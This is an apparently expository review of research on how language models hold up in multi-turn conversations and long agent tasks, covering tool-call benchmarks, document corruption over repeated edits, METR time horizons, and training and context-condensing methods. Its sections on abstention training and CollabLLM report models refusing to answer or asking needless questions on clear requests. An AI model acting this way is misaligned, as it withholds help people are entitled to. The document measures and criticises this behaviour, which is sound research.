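Pass^k counts a task as failed if any of *k* runs fails. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same all-or-nothing rule within a dialogue. It converts seven public benchmarks into a common format with 6,163 conversations. For each request, the model has to pick the right tools from a list of 20, many of them irrelevant.

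Under strict scoring, a dialogue counts only if the model chooses the right tool for every call, while partial credit gives the share of calls with the right tool. Their results include two sizes of Qwen3, both without reasoning:

| | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, strict | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Several calls in one turn, strict | 22.7 | 64.0 |
| Multi-turn, strict | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Multi-turn, partial credit | 25.8 | 38.2 |

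Every other model also scored 0.0 on multi-turn dialogues under strict scoring, including GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With partial credit, the models' scores ranged from 15% to 39%. If a model chooses the right tool 38% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a four-call dialogue only about 2% of the time. The strict score is therefore close to zero for all these models and can't be used to compare them.

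The larger Qwen3 model did better on every measure. Its advantage was greatest when one turn needed several calls, where lower accuracy per call quickly reduces the chance of getting every call right. The multi-turn result is less certain because a score of 8.3% could mean one success in 12 dialogues or five in 60, and the main results come from a single run per model. As described earlier, the two models also differ in how Alibaba trained them.

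Training on tool use, like increasing model size, improved partial credit. After Liang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 390,000 examples of tool use, it earned 39.4% partial credit on multi-turn dialogues, slightly above the 32-billion model, but its strict score stayed at zero. The same kind of training also helped Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and single-turn accuracy improved most at 8 billion.

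These models might still succeed with some real customers despite a strict score of zero. Liang and colleagues compare each call with a fixed reference answer and don't run any tools, so an agent gets no credit for a different but valid approach and can't notice an error and correct it. In τ-bench, by contrast, an agent that looks up the wrong order can look up the right one and still succeed.

### Documents after twenty edits

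People also ask agents to keep working on the same document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how much of the document remains intact when they do. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, music notation and computer code.

The researchers use edits that the model can undo. For example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final document has the same content as the original. A program for each kind of document measures how the two differ, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

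The table's last column shows what would remain after ten round trips if each did the same proportion of damage as the first. GPT-5, for example, kept 91.5% after one round trip, so it would keep about 41% after ten (0.915¹⁰).

| Share of content left | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3% | 45.1% | 23% |
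| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 60.5% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 66.0% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |

Within the GPT-5 generation, Mini did far better than Nano, but the full-size model finished only three points above Mini. Later generations brought steadier gains. GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than GPT-5 after the first two edits but finished 12 points ahead, so a short test would have missed the improvement.

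The damage accumulated, but more slowly than a constant rate of loss would predict. Each edit was a new session in which the model received the current document but not the earlier conversation, so its past mistakes could affect it only through the document. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the researchers reused them, and an edit can't remove the same detail twice. The losses might follow a different pattern in a real conversation, where the earlier exchanges stay in the transcript.

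Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a kind of document if it keeps at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19 models, was ready for only 11 of the 52 kinds. Python code was the exception, with 17 models preserving it without loss. In other kinds of documents, most of the damage came from occasional serious errors rather than many small ones, which makes the damage harder for a user to notice in time.

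Giving models tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help. Four GPT models lost about six more points on average with tools than without them, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The program that provided these tools was basic, so a better-designed agent might do better.

Few people would undo every edit they request, and each round trip gives the model two chances to damage the document. The absolute losses may therefore not apply to ordinary work. The scores are averages over many documents, so they don't show whether a model would do the same damage if it repeated the edits on the same document.

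### The length of task that agents can finish

METR compares agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured as the time a human expert needs rather than how long the agent runs. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

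The same curve gives a horizon for a higher success rate, such as 80%. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 on its older set of tasks and the later Claude Mythos Preview on a newer one:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 19% |

If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's length, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon, whatever that chance was. This follows from the horizon formula for long runs of simple steps, with minutes in place of steps.

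The actual shares are lower, so success falls more gradually with task length than it would if the risk of failure were constant. Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks and solved more very long ones than its 50% horizon would suggest.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. In an extreme case, if an agent always failed a quarter of tasks at every length, its success rate could never exceed 75%, so it would have no 80% horizon even if its 50% horizon were several hours. Another possible reason is that an agent is most likely to fail early in a task, for instance by misunderstanding it, and is less likely to fail after a good start.

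A low share therefore does not prove that an agent's results vary from run to run. METR's curve combines all tasks and runs, so an 80% success rate could come from a consistent agent or an inconsistent one. METR has about eight runs of each task, so it could distinguish these cases by also reporting pass^k.

The gradual fall is bad for anyone who needs dependable results. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes, whereas a constant risk would give about 21 minutes. The tests don't support extrapolating this far, but the estimate shows that a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is little help to a user who can accept only one failure in twenty.

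The 80% horizon grew about sevenfold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and the 50% horizon grew at least threefold. The change of task set probably doesn't explain such large rises, because when METR (2026) remeasured 14 models with the newer tasks, most results fell within the earlier margins of error.

It is less clear whether the 50% and 80% horizons have moved closer together. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its figure for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is only a lower limit. If the true figure were about 33 hours, the model's 80% horizon would be 9% of that, the same share as for Opus 4.5. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers only software tasks. The two Claude models also come from different generations, so the rise in both horizons doesn't isolate the effect of size.

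## Improving conversation without a larger model

Researchers can test whether a model's size limits its reliability by keeping the size fixed and changing its training or how software presents the conversation to it. If the model then does much better in conversation, it already had enough parameters for the task. If the gain is small, or appears only on tasks like those used in training, size may still be the limit.

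### Rewarding a model for waiting

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. If only correct answers are rewarded, the model isn't penalised for guessing or rewarded for waiting for more information. Li and colleagues think this encourages the early answers that hurt performance so much when a task comes in pieces. *ICPO* (2026) reports that standard training of this kind made models overconfident about incomplete requests, and that adding such requests to the training improved multi-turn results by 75% on average. Such standard training may be one reason why o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept no more of their scores than other models in the sharding test.

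Li and colleagues add a reward for abstaining. The model practises on whole conversations that include its own earlier replies, but only the last reply earns a reward:

- If the user has revealed the whole task, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
- If the conversation stops before that, a reply containing the word "Abstain" earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

About one practice conversation in ten stops early. A program checks every reply, so the training needs no human ratings.

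At first, a model rarely gets the right answer at the end of a long conversation, so it has little to learn from. Training therefore starts with whole questions in single messages, and the researchers record the average reward. They then split each question into two pieces, and add another piece whenever the recent average reward reaches 80% of the single-message average. Once the model has passed five pieces, the number of pieces varies at random. Without this gradual increase, the smallest model retained 63% of its single-message score after training, instead of 72%.

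In one example, a user asked how many vines Steve needs to grow his cherry tomatoes. A model without the training assumed ten plants and answered ten vines. It gave the same wrong answer after the user had supplied all the facts. A trained model listed the missing facts and did not answer until the last message, when it correctly said 21.

The researchers trained three Qwen models, all without reasoning, on 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 programming problems. The table averages the models' scores on the four pass/fail tasks from the sharding test. "Single message" means the model received all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o judged whether a reply abstained.

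| | Single message | In pieces | Retained share | Abstains when facts are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.8 | 34.6 | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained | 60.1 | 41.3 | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.9 | 50.6 | 62.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 81.4 | 60.6 | 75.1% | 73.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.6 | 41.1 | 54.6% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained | 77.5 | 58.8 | 76.4% | 67.6% |

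The 71.9% average for the smallest model is probably a little too high. It includes a retained share of 92.5% on database queries, but the published scores for that task (41.1 and 47.7) give 86%, which would lower the average to about 70%.

Scores on single messages hardly changed, so the models did not just get better at the tasks. In conversation, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than Llama 70B did in Laban and Hayashi's experiment (54.9), and slightly higher than GPT-4o (59.1). The comparison is rough because the tests took place separately, but Llama 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller model and about the same single-message score. The smaller model's size was therefore not what limited its conversation scores on these tasks.

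The kind of training matters, though. When Li and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, its average score in conversation fell from 50.6 to 47.9. Gemini was a poor choice to imitate because it does badly itself when a task comes in pieces.

Increasing the reward for abstaining soon hurts performance. When half of the practice conversations stopped early, the smallest model abstained in 93% of cases with missing facts but retained only 27% of its single-message score. Abstaining is much easier to learn than solving the problem. With no reward for abstaining, the model retained 64%, so the improvement comes partly from practice on whole conversations and partly from the reward.

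The abstention figures cover only conversations in which a necessary fact was missing, so they don't count needless refusals. The trained models can't have refused very often once they had all the facts, or their scores would have fallen. But many everyday requests leave out something unimportant, and a user who wants a shortbread recipe may not want to specify the tin size first. Li and colleagues did not test requests like these, and all their users were simulated.

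### The same training at two sizes

Training did not close the gap between the two Qwen3 models in conversation. The larger model scored 16 points higher before training and 19 points higher afterwards. The trained small model retained a larger share of its score than the untrained large one, but still solved fewer tasks (41.3 against 50.6). Size mainly improved the models' performance on complete requests, while training increased the share of that performance they kept in conversation.

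The training used only maths and programming problems, so tasks involving database queries and software tools test whether the benefit carries over to new kinds of problem.

| Points gained in conversation | Maths | Python | Database queries | Software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.6 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.4 | 9.8 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.4 | 10.2 | 26.9 | 14.3 |

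The smallest model improved almost entirely on the kinds of task it had practised. Both larger models also improved on database queries, by more than they did on maths or Python. This suggests that a larger model may learn a more general habit from the same training, which would be a benefit of size that the untrained models don't show. This interpretation is tentative because it rests on a single small model.

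### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning gives a model very little information, since a long conversation produces a single reward of 1 or 0. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, use a more detailed signal. A model can usually solve the task when it receives all the pieces in one message, so they use its answers from that setting to teach the same model what to do in conversation.

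The training has two stages. The model first learns from example conversations, in which the early replies wait or ask for a missing fact and the last reply is one of the model's own correct single-message answers. This alone makes models wait too long. In the second stage, the original model acts as the teacher and receives all the pieces in one message. The copy in training, the student, receives the same pieces over several turns, with its own replies in between. Both then assign probabilities to each next token of the same final answer, and training reduces the average difference between them:

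*L* = (1/*n*) × Σ *D*(*pₜ*, *qₜ*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *pₜ* and *qₜ* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at token *t*, and *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The teacher has no more facts or parameters than the student, so the student can only learn to answer as it would have without the conversation.

Chen and colleagues trained five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems. Before training, each model lost at least 31% of its single-message score in conversation. Afterwards, the models reached 92% to 100% of that score in conversation, with up to a third fewer tokens. Even a 3-billion-parameter model can therefore avoid most of the loss on this task. The five models come from four families, so the results don't show whether larger models benefit more.

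On other tasks (database queries and software tools), the models recovered most of their losses only after further training, which took up to six hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. That is little computing, but a developer can't retrain a general assistant for every kind of request its users might make. The simulated user also revealed every necessary fact in the end, so a model that waited would always get the facts it needed.

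*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses another version of this method to address the model's earlier replies, which can carry mistakes forward. For the early turns, the teacher receives the user's messages without the model's replies. The student still receives those replies but learns to answer as if they were not there. For the last turn, the teacher also receives a restatement of the whole task. With this training, Qwen 2.5 7B's score in conversation rose from 52.8 to 66.1, and its retained share rose from 66.5% to 84.1%.

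Zheng and colleagues conclude that training can remove the part of the loss caused by contamination from earlier replies. However, the restatement in the last turn may have produced some of the gain. They also trained the model on all four kinds of task in the test, so we can't tell from these results whether the gain extends to new kinds. We also can't rank the method against Li's, because the same Qwen model started at 52.8 in one experiment and 41.1 in the other.

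### Judging a reply by what happens next

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The model could immediately write one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not ask for, or it could first ask whether the user wants those steps. A reward based only on the immediate result would give the question no credit, even though it leads to a working program two turns later.

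To estimate this effect, Wu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini play the user and simulate several continuations of the conversation after each possible reply. The reward is the average value of these continuations:

reward = average of (task success − penalty for length + rating for interactivity)

Task success might mean that the final program passes its tests. The penalty counts the tokens the user has to read and write. Another language model supplies the rating. Simulating whole conversations would take too much computation, so the researchers look only a few turns ahead. Two turns gave a good balance between computation and benefit.

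They used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. The table compares one of the best versions with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions.

| | Original | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
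| Interactivity when writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but the trained model scored only 2 to 4 points above the prompted one. The maths set contains 200 problems, so the trained model solved at most eight more. Interactivity improved far more, which is unsurprising since the reward included a rating for it. The tasks have no single-message version, so we can't tell how much of the performance lost in conversation the training recovered.

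Unlike the other training experiments described here, this one included real users. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 201 people each wrote a document with the original, prompted or trained model over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. About 57% of its users rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39% of the original model's users. Ratings of the original model fell during turns 6 to 9, while those of the other two kept rising. The ratings are opinions about a single session and don't show whether the model would help equally well on another day. The study also didn't compare these models with a larger one.

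The training also made the model ask more needless questions on a different kind of task. Wu and colleagues took a version trained only on programming and gave it clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when necessary, the training helps only when at least about a third of all questions are ambiguous.

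Some people in the user study also complained about this. One said the trained model had asked for information they had already given. The prompted model was worse in this respect, and its users took longer than the trained model's.

### Shortening the conversation

Software can also change what the model receives without any training. RECAP and SNOWBALL repeat the user's earlier messages, which makes the transcript longer. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shortens it instead. After four exchanges, a second model condenses them into one short exchange, guided by worked examples of what to keep. It does this while the user continues, and the condensed version replaces the original from the sixth turn. The process repeats as the conversation grows.

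Condensing the conversation history can lose important details, so the system keeps the full history when the user has supplied more than 1,000 tokens in four turns and the model's replies overlap heavily in wording. Without this rule, scores for table captions fell by half.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B both answered the user and condensed the history:

| | Score with full history | Score with condensed history | Tokens of full history | Tokens of condensed history |
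|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | 81.1 | 86.8 | 165 | 124 |
| Maths | 83.5 | 84.8 | 1,260 | 354 |
| Python | 74.7 | 77.3 | 539 | 272 |
| Database queries | 77.0 | 79.4 | 105 | 104 |
| Following an opening instruction | 94.2 | 92.2 | 1,258 | 562 |

The reduction in tokens is statistically significant, but the change in performance is not (*p* = 0.118). On the database task, the score rose by 2.5 points even though only six of the 107 conversations were long enough to condense and nearly all the model's input stayed the same, so a gain of this size could easily arise by chance. Performance also fell slightly on two other tasks that need details from earlier turns. The evidence that the method saves tokens is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

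Singh and colleagues also tested the method with 13 chat models, and all of them did better on conversations of six or more turns. GPT-5, which already had the highest score, gained 3.3%. Llama 70B still did the condensing in these tests, so a small chat model would be relying on the output of a much larger one. Condensing also uses extra tokens, but as conversations get longer, the total falls below what sending the full history would use.

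It is unclear how much of the multi-turn loss this removes. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 79% on the first four tasks with its full history, while Laban and Hayashi measured 55%. Scoring explains part of the difference. Singh and colleagues found that the original maths scorer rejected some correct answers when the number was not at the end of the reply, so they added a language model to check them. If such replies are more common in conversation than after a single message, the original experiment overstated the loss on maths.

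The condensing examples came from outside the test tasks, and the method also helped when the researchers inserted irrelevant messages. But the conversations had at most 12 turns, and none involved real users or agents carrying out long tasks.

Users can also keep irrelevant material out of the transcript. In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025) present software that lets a programmer save a conversation, explore another idea in a separate branch, and return to the saved point. They tested it on 30 invented programming scenarios. In one, a developer asks about slow database queries, spends several turns on unrelated topics such as switching to another web framework, and then returns to the original problem. GPT-4 answered the final question once with the whole conversation and once without the digressions.

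Removing the digressions cut the history from 31 messages to 13, but quality rose by only 2.5%, from 8.46 to 8.67 out of 10. The improvement is statistically significant and came mostly from better focus and use of context, while technical accuracy barely changed (9.03 and 9.07). GPT-4 also judged the answers, and no real programmers took part. Even this small gain depends on favourable conditions, because the researchers chose digressions they knew to be irrelevant, while a programmer has to decide whether to open a branch before knowing whether the idea will be useful.
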